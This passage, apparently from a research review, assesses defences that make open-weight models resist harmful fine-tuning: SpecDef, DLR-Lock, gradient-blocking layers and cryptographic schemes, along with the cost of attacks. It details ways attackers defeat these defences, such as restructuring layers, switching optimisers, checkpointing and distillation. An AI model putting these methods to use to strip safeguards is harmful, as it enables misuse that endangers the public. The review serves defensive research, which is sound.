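O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but their original announcement made a limited claim. They described their models as tamper-resistant if the WMDP-Bio score stayed below the unfiltered model's after an attack. They hoped filtering would be enough against attackers with little data, but did not expect it to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data. They also invited others to look for situations in which filtering was weaker than their tests suggested. Rosati and colleagues' attack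 may be one of these, though its attacker has more than a thousand questions that experts wrote for the test being used.

Glarou and Jaggi report no rescaling test of DETER. They chose the attacker's learning rate separately for each model, which guards against the simplest form of the problem. But in their main experiments the attacker used the same peak rate for all the weights, whereas rescaling in effect gives queries and keys different rates. If an attacker rescaled both models to learn as fast as possible, the twentyfold advantage over filtering might therefore shrink, or it might grow if the filtered model gained more.

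### What a guarantee would have to bound

A guarantee of slow relearning has to limit how much progress an attack can make at each step. Suppose that the gradient is never larger than G anywhere the attack can go. A step with learning rate η then moves the weights by at most ηG and lowers the loss by at most ηG². If the loss starts at L₀ and the attacker needs to reach ε, the number of steps is at least

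(L₀ − ε) / (ηG²)

In the one-weight network with a learning rate of 0.1, L₀ is 0.5, ε is 0.01 and G is 1, so the formula guarantees that the attack takes at least five steps. It takes 19, so the guarantee is correct but loose. At a learning rate of 1, the formula guarantees at least one step, and the attack takes exactly one.

Each part of the formula is hard to control in a language model. The limit G must hold along every path the attacker might take, and gradients can grow as the network's internal features change. Rescaling can also raise G. With α = 8, the gradient for the keys becomes eight times larger, which could cut the guaranteed number of steps by a factor of up to 64. The attacker chooses η, so the guarantee also needs a reason why higher learning rates would fail, such as high curvature. It must also cover other update rules and any change to the weights that takes little compute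 to make before training begins.

Rosati and colleagues instead give conditions under which an attack provably succeeds quickly. They use the tangent kernel, which describes how a gradient step on one example changes the outputs for the others. If these changes always reduce the errors at some minimum rate, and the learning rate is low enough for the curvature, each step cuts the remaining excess loss by at least a fixed fraction. If that fraction is a tenth, 44 steps remove at least 99% of the excess loss. The result gives a maximum for the number of steps an attack needs, but a defender needs a guaranteed minimum. Measuring the kernel at release would not provide one, because the kernel can change during training.

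They leave open what happens under natural gradient descent, a method designed so that its steps depend as little as possible on how the weights are scaled. Running it on a large model would take a lot of computation, but it would compare filtered and unfiltered models more fairly, because neither could gain much from the way its weights happen to be scaled. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues had already suggested that defenders turn to cryptography and architectural changes instead.

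## The view that resistance can be built into geometry or architecture

Another view is that defenders should start from how training works. Gradient descent follows known mathematical rules, so a defender may be able to work out in advance which weights or architectures make fine-tuning slow or increase the computing resources it needs. By contrast, removing knowledge from a model doesn't guarantee slow relearning, and training a finished model to resist works only if gradient descent happens to find suitable weights. SpecDef, the rescaling method from Rosati and colleagues, builds in resistance by changing the geometry of the loss so that gradient descent can take only tiny steps. DLR-Lock, from Sakamoto and colleagues at Apple, changes the architecture so that each step needs more computing resources.

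### Why high curvature forces small steps

A network with one weight θ and the loss ½L(θ − y)², where y is the target and L is the curvature, has the gradient L(θ − y). A step with learning rate η therefore multiplies the weight's distance from the target by 1 − ηL. At a rate of 1/L, the weight reaches the target in one step. Above 2/L, each step moves it farther away. The one-weight network in earlier examples had a curvature of 1, so the limit on its learning rate was 2. Raising the curvature to one million lowers that limit to two millionths.

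High curvature alone would not slow this attacker, who could still finish in a single step by using a learning rate of 1/L. Training slows down when it must also move other weights, along which the loss is much flatter. If a second weight has a curvature of 1 and both are trained at the same rate, the first weight limits that rate to about one millionth. The second then covers only a millionth of its remaining distance per step and takes about 693,000 steps to get halfway. Rounding can make this worse, because a computer stores each weight with limited precision and a small enough step leaves the stored number unchanged.

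In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues build on classical results about the number of steps that gradient descent needs. For a bowl-shaped loss, the best method that uses only gradients gets within ε of the minimum in about

√(2Ld²/ε)

steps, where d is the distance from the starting weights to the minimum. Raising L by a factor of 100 multiplies this number by ten. These are worst-case figures, however. Some losses with high curvature really do take that long, but a particular fine-tuning run may finish much sooner, so a high L doesn't prove that a given attack will be slow.

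### Three ways to slow gradient descent

A defender could place the weights in a bad local minimum, move them far from any solution to the harmful task, or raise the curvature of the loss. The first two are difficult because bad minima are rare and hard to find, and pretrained weights start close to good solutions. Rosati and colleagues add that an attacker can escape a bad minimum by adding random noise to the training steps, and that earlier attempts to move the weights away by gradient ascent did not work. Raising the curvature is more feasible because a defender can increase it enormously without changing what the model does.

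They also considered making the gradients so noisy that an attacker could not estimate them. Other researchers had already defeated a similar method when it was used to defend against adversarial inputs.

The arguments against using bad minima or distance to resist fine-tuning rely on results about typical networks. They are a good reason to try curvature first, but they don't rule out the other two approaches.

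### How SpecDef raises the curvature

Each layer of a network multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights. This is equivalent to rotating the list (sometimes with a reflection), then stretching or shrinking it along perpendicular directions, then rotating the result. The stretching factors are the matrix's singular values. A matrix with singular values 3 and 2 triples the input along one direction and doubles it along another.

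Rosati and colleagues proved that the sharpest curvature of the loss is at least as large as the top singular value of a chosen weight matrix, multiplied by several terms that depend on the rest of the network. Inflating that singular value therefore raises the minimum possible curvature. Two of the other terms measure how well the direction the matrix stretches most lines up with the directions that matter elsewhere in the network. If they don't line up, the minimum is close to zero. SpecDef (spectral deformation) therefore inflates several singular values in several layers.

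The method splits each chosen layer in two to keep the network's outputs the same. Suppose the original singular values are 3 and 2 and the multiplier, α, is 1,000. One new layer has singular values 3,000 and 2, and the other shrinks the first direction by a factor of 1,000 and leaves the second alone, so together they compute exactly what the original layer did. The extra layer is necessary because most modern networks apply a nonlinear function between layers that, unlike a ReLU, does not pass a scale factor through unchanged, so the next existing layer could not simply undo the scaling.

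The method requires no training, and changing ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with 20 billion weights, took less than 15 seconds. To choose the multiplier α, a defender can look for the lowest learning rate at which the model still learns. This is about 10⁻⁶ for many language models, so Rosati and colleagues suggest starting with an α of a million. The aim is that any learning rate low enough for stable training will be too low to change the weights.

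### What SpecDef withstood

Rosati and colleagues increased the top 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers of Llama-3.1-8B, then fine-tuned the model at five learning rates with three random seeds. They counted the defence as successful in a run if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, doubled before the attack reached its goal.

One test used a version of the model that had unlearned hazardous biology. Without SpecDef, its WMDP-Bio score passed 60% within about 120 steps at every learning rate. With a SpecDef multiplier of 2,500 or more, every run broke down. A multiplier of one billion changed scores on general tests by no more than a point.

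The results on harmful requests are less reassuring. At the lowest learning rate, the unmodified model took 293 steps to pass a harmfulness score of 0.6. With a multiplier of 10,000, the average score was about the same after 13 steps, although perplexity doubled in at least one of the three runs. Harmfulness stayed near zero at every rate only when the multiplier was a million. GPT-OSS-20B showed the same pattern under parameter-efficient fine-tuning. With a multiplier of 1,000, the attack at the lowest rate took 16 steps instead of 580, and with 10,000 every run broke down.

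As in the rescaled two-weight network, higher curvature makes each stable step more effective, until no step is stable. A defender who picks too small a multiplier therefore helps the attacker, and a multiplier large enough for one task may be too small for another.

Rosati and colleagues also used SpecDef to protect Stable Diffusion, an image generator, after an earlier method had erased its ability to produce nudity. Fine-tuning brought nudity back in about 119 of 205 images without further protection, in 62 with IMMA, an earlier defence, and in none with SpecDef. In a separate test, the unprotected model and the one protected by IMMA recovered an erased Van Gogh style within ten passes through the training data, whereas SpecDef prevented recovery for 50. These results show that the attack failed, but they don't show whether the model was still usable afterwards, because a broken model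 would also fail to produce nudity or the Van Gogh style.

Some optimisers estimate the curvature and adjust the step in each direction to match, which should cancel SpecDef's effect. Rosati and colleagues tested three. Sophia failed at a multiplier of 1,000, and AdaHessian failed completely by 10,000. Muon did best, failing in every run only at a multiplier of 100,000. At its highest learning rate, it passed 60% on WMDP-Bio in about 140 steps with a multiplier of 1,000, compared with 316 steps on the unmodified model. These optimisers approximate the curvature to save compute, and the approximations seem to become unreliable when the curvature is so extreme.

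### The k-th-root limit

All of these attackers left the model's structure alone. Rosati and colleagues also proved what an attacker can do by changing it. Let M be the largest singular value in any of the network's n weight matrices. By adding at most (k − 1)·n layers that have no nonlinear function between them, an attacker can lower the largest singular value to

M^(1/k)

without changing the model's outputs. Several modest stretches in a row have the same effect as one huge stretch.

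Suppose M is 10⁶. If the attacker replaces each matrix with three (k = 3), the largest singular value falls to 100, because 100 × 100 × 100 is a million. With k = 6, it falls to 10. The number of layers grows in proportion to k, and so, roughly, does the compute needed for each training step. The defender has to square M to make the attacker double k. For example, if the defender raises M from a million to a trillion, the attacker needs k = 12 instead of 6 to reduce the largest singular value to 10.

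The experiments support this. In Llama-3.1-8B with a single protected layer, one added layer was enough to restore learning against a multiplier of 10⁵, two against 10⁶ and three against 10⁹. Protecting every layer made the attack more demanding, because even moderate singular values compound when they occur throughout the network. On SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small chat model, the attacker had to make the protected model about four times larger for a multiplier of 10⁵, six times for 10⁶ and ten times for 10⁷. At 10⁷, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the average step time from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. These increases are real but small, given that the defence made training impossible for anyone who did not know about it.

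The attack can require even fewer resources. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that SpecDef does not hide its paired layers, and that an attacker who recognises a pair can combine it into the original layer. The linear resource requirement matters only if the defender finds a way to disguise the change.

The theorem assumes that the data are bounded and that the nonlinear parts of the network do not greatly magnify small differences. Under these conditions, a defender can raise the curvature without limit only through the weight matrices, and the attack applies to any defence that does so. The theorem doesn't cover a defence that increases the computation per step rather than the number of steps. Nor does it prove that training will succeed once the singular values are lower, so the evidence for that has to come from the experiments. Rosati and colleagues extend the conclusion to every method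 that slows convergence, but this extension relies on their earlier argument against bad minima and distance, which is not a proof.

### A test on a genomic model

*Safeguarding open-weight genomic foundation models through weight locking* (Karatzikos, Vasilopoulou et al., 2026) applied SpecDef to Evo-1, a model trained on DNA sequences. Developers of such models often leave the genomes of viruses that infect humans out of the training data, but plenty of viral data is available for fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering gave protein models little lasting protection for the same reason. A lock on the weights could therefore be especially useful for genomic models.

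Karatzikos and colleagues measured the model's performance on three tasks involving human viruses. Ordinary fine-tuning of the strongly locked model made it worse than before at predicting whether a virus causes disease and which hosts it infects. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning brought no improvement. An informed attacker who split the inflated matrices into chains of two, three or five recovered the ability to predict disease, but using more compute. These results match those on language models, where attackers who knew about the lock also did much better than those who didn't.

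### Blocking only harmful training

SpecDef slows training on every subject, but Rosati and colleagues suggested that a later version might tie particular singular values to particular kinds of data. *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety*, a July 2026 follow-up by Rosati, Dadsetan and colleagues, pursues selective control. A finite-sample guarantee accounts for the defender having to estimate the curvature from only some examples of the harmful material. In their October paper on removing information, Rosati and colleagues say their curvature work gives convergence guarantees "under specified attack assumptions". Such guarantees cover only attacks that fit those assumptions. If the assumptions allow the attacker to restructure the network, the guarantees must also hold after the singular values have fallen to their k-th root.

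*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* combines high curvature with flat regions. It raises the condition number of the harmful loss, the ratio of its sharpest curvature to its gentlest. It also trains the model so that one fixed-length step along the harmful gradient barely lowers the harmful loss, giving most weight to the examples whose loss such a step would lower most. An attacker who starts in a flat region makes little progress at first. Rosati and colleagues doubt that simply flattening the loss can work, because low curvature lets an attacker use a higher learning rate. To withstand longer steps, the flat region would have to extend well beyond the step length used in the defensive training.

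*Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes adding a layer that blocks harmful training while allowing harmless training. The layer multiplies the model's internal representation by a matrix chosen to send harmful inputs close to zero, then applies a cubic function. The slope of x³ is 3x², which is near zero when x is, so harmful examples produce almost no gradient. Harmless fine-tuning shifted the boundary between the two kinds of input but left them largely distinguishable.

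The protection fails if some harmful examples get through. One test of this method set the threshold to block 95% of harmful examples at the start. At that rate, an attacker with 200 examples would still have about ten that worked, and ten were enough for Qi and colleagues to remove much of an ordinary chat model's tendency to refuse. Sakamoto and colleagues raise a more general problem with such barriers. An attacker who can separate the barrier from the rest of the network can remove it, so it has to be learned as an integral part of the model. But the better such a barrier blocks gradients, the harder it is for the defender to keep the model working well.

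### Using optimisation to defeat optimisation

Sakamoto and colleagues argue that searching for resistant weights is self-defeating. The defender has to use gradient descent to reach a point where gradient descent fails. The attacker, who has the same network, can calculate the same gradients.

They tested a simple version of this on a two-layer network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Starting from the trained weights, they used gradient descent to try to increase either the distance from the original weights or the total curvature while keeping the outputs the same. They tried 29 ways of balancing the two goals at three learning rates. In every run, a large increase changed the outputs. Weights that satisfy both goals do exist, because the two layers can be rescaled to increase both the distance and the curvature without changing the outputs. Gradient descent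 did not find them, even when it had to raise the curvature in only part of the network.

The experiment is suggestive but limited, because it used one small network and neither distance nor total curvature directly measures how hard fine-tuning is. A defender can also devote far more resources to a single search than most attackers can. The objection is strongest against methods such as TAR that use gradients to search for resistance.

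It doesn't apply to SpecDef's splitting of layers, since the new weights are calculated directly with algebra. But an attacker can usually use algebra to undo such changes. Sakamoto and colleagues point out that the known changes that preserve a network's outputs follow simple patterns, such as scaling, reordering or inserting a matrix and its inverse, so an informed attacker can detect and reverse them with negligible effort.

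An attacker can sometimes overcome rescaled weights by changing the optimiser, without undoing the rescaling. Sakamoto and colleagues made one matrix 100 times larger and another 100 times smaller, then trained both so that their product would match a target. Plain gradient descent diverged at two of three learning rates and stalled at the third. Adam succeeded at all three, though more slowly than it did from balanced matrices. A defender therefore seems to need a change that an attacker can't overcome by switching optimisers or reverse with simple algebra.

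### Cheap to run, costly to train

DLR-Lock relies on the fact that training a network takes more memory than running it. When a network runs, each layer can discard its input as soon as it has calculated its output. Training works backwards from the loss through every layer to find the gradient, which requires keeping the intermediate results. A very deep network can therefore need little memory to run but a great deal to train.

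A language model alternates between attention layers and blocks that process each token separately. DLR-Lock replaces every one of these blocks with a long chain of thin layers. Each thin layer updates a list h of d numbers by the rule

h ← h + a·U·σ(V·norm(h))

Here norm rescales the list to a standard size, V reduces it to r numbers, σ is a nonlinear function, U expands the result back to d numbers, and a is a learned multiplier. Because r is much smaller than d, each layer has only about 2dr weights, so many layers can fit within the original block's total number of weights, and halving r doubles the number of layers.

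Training has to store about 3d numbers per token per layer, however small r is. In the smallest Qwen3 model, d is 1,024 and r is 32, so each block becomes a chain of 141 layers, and training stores about 430,000 numbers per token per block. The memory for these blocks grows in proportion to d/r, which is 32 here. Sakamoto and colleagues prove that the cost ratio κ also grows at least in proportion to d/r for an attacker who uses ordinary fine-tuning and keeps every intermediate result. The proof assumes that the locked model needs as many training tokens as the original, that the blocks account for most of the memory, and that a processor's speed is proportional to the number of tokens that fit in its memory at once.

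The assumption that attackers keep every intermediate result matters most, because they can easily avoid doing so. Gradient checkpointing, a standard technique, stores only some of the results and recalculates the rest when needed. Recalculating each one once increases the arithmetic by only a third. The proof therefore doesn't establish a resource ratio of d/r against the attack that needs the fewest resources, which is what κ is supposed to measure. The case that DLR-Lock adds more than that extra third depends on experiments.

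### How much more the attacker pays

Sakamoto and colleagues fine-tuned locked and unlocked versions of Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 billion weights) on Wikipedia articles at four learning rates, using checkpointing for the locked model. The locked model never reached the unlocked model's best loss, and it needed 4.8 times as many tokens as the unlocked model to reach the lowest loss it achieved. Checkpointing adds a third more arithmetic for recalculation, so the locked model needed at least 6.4 times as much arithmetic overall. It also took 109 times as many hours of processor time. At 1.7 billion weights, the ratios rose to 10 for tokens, 13.3 for arithmetic and 189 for processor time.

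The ratios in processor time are upper estimates, because the code was not optimised and the ratios include the slowdown from simply running the chains. Sakamoto and colleagues wrote faster code for running the locked model but not for training it, and they argue that training can't speed up as much because it has to move far more data in and out of memory. That is plausible, though an attacker with good engineers could probably narrow the gap.

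They also locked models they had pretrained themselves and compared the locked and unlocked versions on several tasks. The table shows how many times more tokens and processor time the locked versions needed.

| Fine-tuning task | Tokens, 0.6B | Tokens, 8B | Time, 0.6B | Time, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 2.5 | 2.4 | 62 | 40 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 1.8 | 1.6 | 48 | 28 |
| Computer code | 1.5 | 1.6 | 40 | 27 |
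| Unsafe answers to prompts | 3.2 | 1.9 | 39 | 17 |
| Film-review sentiment | 1.0 | 0.9 | 29 | 15 |

The token columns for sentiment compare the training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy. The time columns for unsafe answers compare how long each version took to reach its own best loss, and nobody checked whether the resulting models gave more harmful answers. Because κ has to hold for every task, it can be no larger than the smallest ratio, which is about 15 in measured time. Better code could make that ratio much smaller, since the locked 8-billion-weight model learned sentiment in slightly fewer steps than the unlocked one.

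Sakamoto and colleagues also varied the length of the chains from 142 layers down to one, keeping the number of weights roughly constant. All the locked models levelled off at about the same loss, which was higher than the unlocked model's. The deeper chains took more time and memory to train, as intended, but depth was not the reason the locked models learned less well. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute the weaker learning to the difference in structure between the new blocks and the ones they replaced, which is present even when the chain has only one layer. This side effect has been observed, but no theory yet predicts its size.

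### Attacks that take the lock into account

Freezing the chains and training only the rest of the model saves an attacker less memory than one would expect. The gradient still has to pass back through every thin layer, and training must store another d numbers per token for the normalisation in each one. Sakamoto and colleagues tried parameter-efficient fine-tuning on the attention layers of the locked Qwen3-0.6B. Without checkpointing, it ran out of memory on a processor with 80 gigabytes, although the model has only 0.6 billion weights. With checkpointing, it reached a loss of 2.64, compared with 2.50 for full fine-tuning of the locked model and 2.34 for the unlocked model.

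The most important attack converts the chains back into ordinary blocks by training new blocks to imitate them. The attacker only has to run the locked model, which avoids the compute needed to train through the chains. On Qwen3-0.6B, a useful conversion took 7.5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, slightly more than locking the model had taken and about 50 times as many as one fine-tuning run. That is also about a fifth of the compute-optimal pretraining budget, the amount of compute for which a model of this size gives the best results, though developers often pretrain small models for much longer. The converted model was still improving when the runs ended, so a full recovery would take more compute. An attacker without the text used for locking would also get somewhat worse results from the same compute, as Sakamoto and colleagues found when they substituted other web text.

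They conclude that nobody with a single task would convert the locked model first. But if fine-tuning it directly really took 109 times as much processor time, converting it first would take less, at about 50 times, provided that the converted model was good enough. So either the 109-fold figure is too high for direct fine-tuning or conversion is the better option, and in both cases the practical ratio for this model is closer to 50, or lower.

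The conversion also takes little compute in absolute terms. One modern data-centre processor working at 40% of its peak speed would perform 7.5 × 10¹⁸ operations in about five hours, not counting the time to run the locked model. A larger model would take much longer, but the conversion has to be done only once. Anyone with a copy of the converted model can then fine-tune it with the usual amount of compute.

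### The price to legitimate users

Fine-tuning a model protected by DLR-Lock takes the same extra resources whatever the purpose. SpecDef is harsher, since an innocent user can't fine-tune the model at all without undoing the defense. But SpecDef leaves the model's outputs essentially unchanged, while DLR-Lock only approximates the original model.

How close the approximation comes depends on the model and on how much training the defender uses to lock it. Locking lowered the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 40.3% to 36.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, from 55.4% to 48.5% for Qwen3-1.7B, and from 73.0% to 58.1% for Qwen3-8B. The last drop, of 14.9 points, is larger than the 12.6 points that TAR's biology model lost. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between the text used for locking and Qwen3's own pretraining text, and to not increasing the amount of locking training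 with the size of the model.

In the models pretrained and locked on the same text, no score fell by more than three points. But those models scored close to chance on MMLU even before locking, so we can't tell from them whether better-matched text would have prevented the loss of knowledge. Tripling the second stage of locking returned Qwen3-0.6B's predictions of Wikipedia text to their original level, which suggests that a developer could recover at least some of the lost quality this way.

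Running the model also takes longer. With the faster code and a chain of 143 layers, the locked 8-billion-weight model took 2.35 times as long to process prompts of about 1,000 tokens and 1.22 times as long for prompts of about 33,000. Chains of 35 layers reduced these figures to 1.24 and 1.04. A shorter chain still has the side effect on learning, but training then requires much less extra memory and time, and those extra requirements were the part of the defence with a theoretical basis.

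### Secrets and cryptography

DLR-Lock doesn't depend on a secret in the weights, apart from the advantage of knowing which text the developer used, but some other designs do. Sakamoto and colleagues discuss one in which developers switch off a hidden subset of the weights during pretraining, so that an attacker who trains all the weights works against the model's structure. They point out that simple statistics, such as the size of the weights, might reveal the hidden subset. The published comparison is also weak evidence about the design's effect on quality, because the models with and without the hidden subset both scored close to chance.

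Cryptography offers a better way to use secrets, because a cryptographer can build a problem that is easy for anyone with the key and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible for everyone else. This would avoid having to search for a hard problem by gradient descent. Rosati and colleagues name functional encryption, hardware attestation and model compilation as possible routes to real security guarantees. All three would need strong assumptions, and the paper leaves them to future work.

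Functional encryption lets the holder of a special key compute one chosen function of encrypted data and learn nothing else about the data. A developer could in principle release encrypted weights with a key that yields only the model's answers. This would work only if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe and the scheme is fast enough for billions of weights.

With hardware attestation, a chip proves to the developer which software it is running, and the developer supplies the key to the weights only if that software doesn't allow training. The developer has to trust the chip's maker, and the chip has to protect the key from an attacker who owns it and can take it apart. Model compilation would turn the network into a program that runs but is hard to turn back into trainable weights. This would require a proof, or at least long experience, to show that nobody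 can reverse the process, because an attacker may still be able to recover the weights from a program that is difficult to read.

All three would protect the weights by making them unreadable or unusable outside approved conditions. Users could run the model but not freely inspect or modify it, so it would no longer be fully open-weight. Even if the encryption were perfect, users could still distill the model.

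## Whether a limited cost barrier is worth having

Cryptography might one day make harmful fine-tuning infeasible, but the defences tested so far can at most make it more expensive. People who accept this still disagree about whether a modest extra cost is worth having. They differ over what an attack costs, how fast that cost is falling, whether it rises with model size, and which attackers a safeguard has to stop.

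### A price that keeps falling

Sceptics argue that the best safeguard is cheap to undo. One estimated in 2026 that the longest attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which had 6.9 billion weights, cost about $200 in computing time.

The $200 figure is rough and probably too high. The filtered models withstood the attack, so undoing the filter in the same way would cost more. But the attack took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, which one modern data-centre processor running at 40% of its peak speed could perform in about nine hours. Renting one for a few dollars an hour would bring the total to tens of dollars, the range that Casper and colleagues give for attacks lasting thousands of steps. A better attack costs even less. With a higher learning rate, Rosati and colleagues took the filtered model past 60% on WMDP-Bio in about 126 steps, and they now suspect that filtering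 gives little or no real resistance.

Computing also gets cheaper, and the sceptical calculation uses two rates for this. At the slow rate, costs fall by a factor of 1.4 a year because chips improve. At the fast rate they fall by a factor of 4.2, because better algorithms and data also cut the compute needed to train a model of a given ability to a third each year. Suppose a safeguard has to keep an attack above $10,000 for three years while governments and laboratories prepare other protections. Today, the attack must then cost

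10,000 × 1.4³ ≈ $27,000 at the slow rate, or

10,000 × 4.2³ ≈ $740,000 at the fast rate.

These are about 137 and 3,700 times the $200 estimate.

Falling costs also lower the most that a safeguard can make an attacker spend, which is the price of training a new model. Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences with 40 billion weights, cost an estimated $10 million to train. At the slow rate, an equivalent model would still cost more than $100,000 to train after 13 years. At the fast rate, it would cost less than $100,000 in just over three years and less than $10,000 within five, at which point even a perfect safeguard could not make a determined attacker spend more than $10,000.

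### Current estimates of the two rates

The slow rate is close to the latest figures. *Chip performance per dollar*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the performance a dollar buys grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, the attack would have to cost $33,000 today instead of $27,000. Growth was about 6% a year until mid-2024 and roughly 100% a year after that, so a forecast for any three-year period could be well off.

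The fast rate is much less certain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but it uses the price of running models, not of training them. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, gives a best guess that the training compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a higher estimate. Combining the tenfold guess with the growth in chip performance gives a factor of about 15 a year, and at that rate the attack would have to cost $33 million today.

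But better training methods don't reduce the arithmetic in each fine-tuning step on a released model, because its weights stay the same. Attackers may find ways to use fewer steps, but nobody seems to have measured how fast that happens. The rate for chips is therefore the safer guide to the cost of fine-tuning a particular model, while the combined rate describes the cost of replacing it. This makes the $740,000 requirement look too strict.

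The ceiling is still a worry because, if training costs fell by a factor of 15 a year, an equivalent of Evo 2 would cost about $3,000 to train after three years. This extrapolation is shaky because the estimates come from language models. Epoch AI's author also attributes most of the gains to better data and to a few innovations that help more in larger training runs, and someone training a DNA model on a small budget might not benefit from either.

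### How cost grows with model size

The $200 estimate is for a fairly small model. To extend it to larger ones, the sceptical case assumes that

C = C₀(N/N₀)ᵏ

where C is the cost of undoing the safeguard in a model with N weights, and C₀ is the known cost at size N₀. The exponent k determines how fast the cost grows. A model ten times larger costs the same to attack if k is 0, ten times as much if k is 1, and a hundred times as much if k is 2.

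A model with 700 billion weights is 100 times larger than one with N₀ = 7 billion. For the cost of an attack to rise from C₀ = $200 to $27,000, 100ᵏ must be about 137, so k must be about 1.07. The table gives the values of k that would keep the cost above $10,000 for three years at each rate.

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost needed today | k at 70 billion weights | k at 700 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
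| 1.4 times | $27,000 | 2.14 | 1.07 |
| 4.2 times | $740,000 | 3.57 | 1.78 |
| 15 times | $33 million | 5.2 | 2.6 |

In a model that uses all its weights for every token, the arithmetic per token is proportional to N. So k is 1 if an attack needs the same number of tokens at every size, and exceeds 1 only if larger models need more. For the 700-billion-weight model, a k of 1.07 means 37% more tokens than at 7 billion, and a k of 1.78 means 37 times as many. Sceptics expect the number of tokens to fall as models grow, since larger models learn from fewer examples and are better at filling gaps from related knowledge. Many of the largest models also use only some of their weights for each token, so attacking them takes less computation than the formula suggests.

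There is some evidence on k, all from much smaller models. Rathi and Radford found that as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, the fine-tuning needed to undo filtering shrank as a share of pretraining. They gave each model training data in proportion to its size, so the cost of pretraining grew with the square of N. The shrinking share therefore shows only that k was below 2, which is not necessarily bad for the defender. The share needed to undo RMU, an unlearning method, shrank faster, so k is lower for unlearning than for filtering.

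Glarou and Jaggi's token counts imply an exponent k of about 0.9 for document filtering, 1.2 for token filtering and 1.8 for DETER. Even with a k of 1.8, an attack that costs a few cents at one billion weights would cost only about $3,000 at 700 billion, so a defender needs a high starting cost as well as a high exponent. These values are based on how long one kind of attack takes to match a given loss on medical papers. Nobody knows whether they hold for the best attack, or for models hundreds of times larger.

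### What a small barrier can stop

The strongest argument for modest barriers is that they can keep people from removing a model's refusals by accident. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents doesn't want to remove the refusals, so it won't search for a learning rate that removes them, even if computing gets cheaper.

The value of a limited barrier against casual misuse is harder to judge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) expects many users to lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but considers highly motivated malicious actors a concern. Lack of skill is becoming less of an obstacle, because AI agents can increasingly do the engineering for people who can't.

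Casual users may not need to remove a model's safeguards themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, distinguish four kinds of attacker: ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. They warn that a professional team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. A barrier therefore deters casual users only if it also stops everyone willing to publish an altered model, or if hosting sites remove the altered copies, which the sites find difficult.

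This probably matters more for refusals than for dangerous knowledge. Many people want a chatbot that never refuses, so someone will make one and share it. Far fewer would spend money restoring a model's knowledge of virology and then give the model away.

For biological weapons, it isn't clear that a $10,000 barrier would change anyone's plans. Someone who can pay for laboratory work can also pay $10,000, and the cost of the laboratory may already exclude those who can't. The case for a barrier then depends on how long it delays an attacker. Even sceptics accept delay as a reasonable aim, but it helps only if people use the time, for example to require companies that synthesise DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences.

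A safeguard's drawbacks matter as well. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering took very little compute and barely reduced general ability, so even a small benefit could justify it. TAR's loss of general knowledge is a large sacrifice for resistance to a few dozen more fine-tuning steps.

### Which attack budget to assume

Published defences have mostly been tested against very small attacks. In an online exchange about RepNoise, a critic pointed out that its developers had tested it against a single pass through 10,000 examples, which is tiny next to pretraining. The critic argued that developers should plan for an attack budget of at least $1 million if the threat is the open-source community making chat models more compliant, and closer to 1% to 10% of the cost of training the model from scratch if it is a large state or a large terrorist group. The critic saw no promising way to make fine-tuning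 hard for attackers with that much money, even by trying to block all fine-tuning.

These budgets are far larger than any in the experiments. One million dollars is 5,000 times the $200 estimate, and a 700-billion-weight model would need a k of 1.85 to cost that much to attack today. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack used about 0.05% as many tokens as pretraining, so an attacker with 1% to 10% of the pretraining budget could train for roughly 18 to 180 times as long.

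One of RepNoise's developers agreed that the tested attacks were very small and that the field had not worked out how a defence's strength relates to the budget needed to overcome it. The developer conceded that such defences would do nothing against groups able to train their own models, but said they could still be useful against anyone with a smaller budget. The developer also imagined a future in which training a leading model costs billions of dollars and governments can detect anyone attempting it. In that future, a defence that made an attack cost nearly as much would also expose the attackers to detection.

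The reply gives a good reason to pursue strong resistance but not weak resistance, because a $200 attack would attract no attention. Both positions are also compatible with testing different safeguards against different attack budgets. A developer who wants refusals to survive ordinary customisation can test this without a malicious attacker, but one who justifies a release by the model's lack of virology knowledge has to assume an attacker who would pay to restore it.

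### How far experts would rely on it

Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether models can be made resistant enough to create a meaningful barrier to misuse. They still favour the research because they think several imperfect measures, including filtering, gradual release and ways of tracing altered models, can together reduce risk substantially. But they warn that some models might enable acute misuse if released openly, whatever their safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats that warning and adds that a worst-case assessment has to examine what a model can do after malicious fine-tuning.

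Tse and colleagues turn this into rules for release. Their framework, published in November 2026, comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models. Under the framework, developers must test a model under adversarial fine-tuning before release and judge it by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it. They should release the weights without restriction only if the remaining risk is acceptable even for maliciously altered versions. If the risk is tolerable only with further measures, they should release the model gradually or with restrictions, and if it crosses a red line, they should suspend the release. Tse and colleagues describe filtering as one of the most durable defences available, but advise against relying on it alone.

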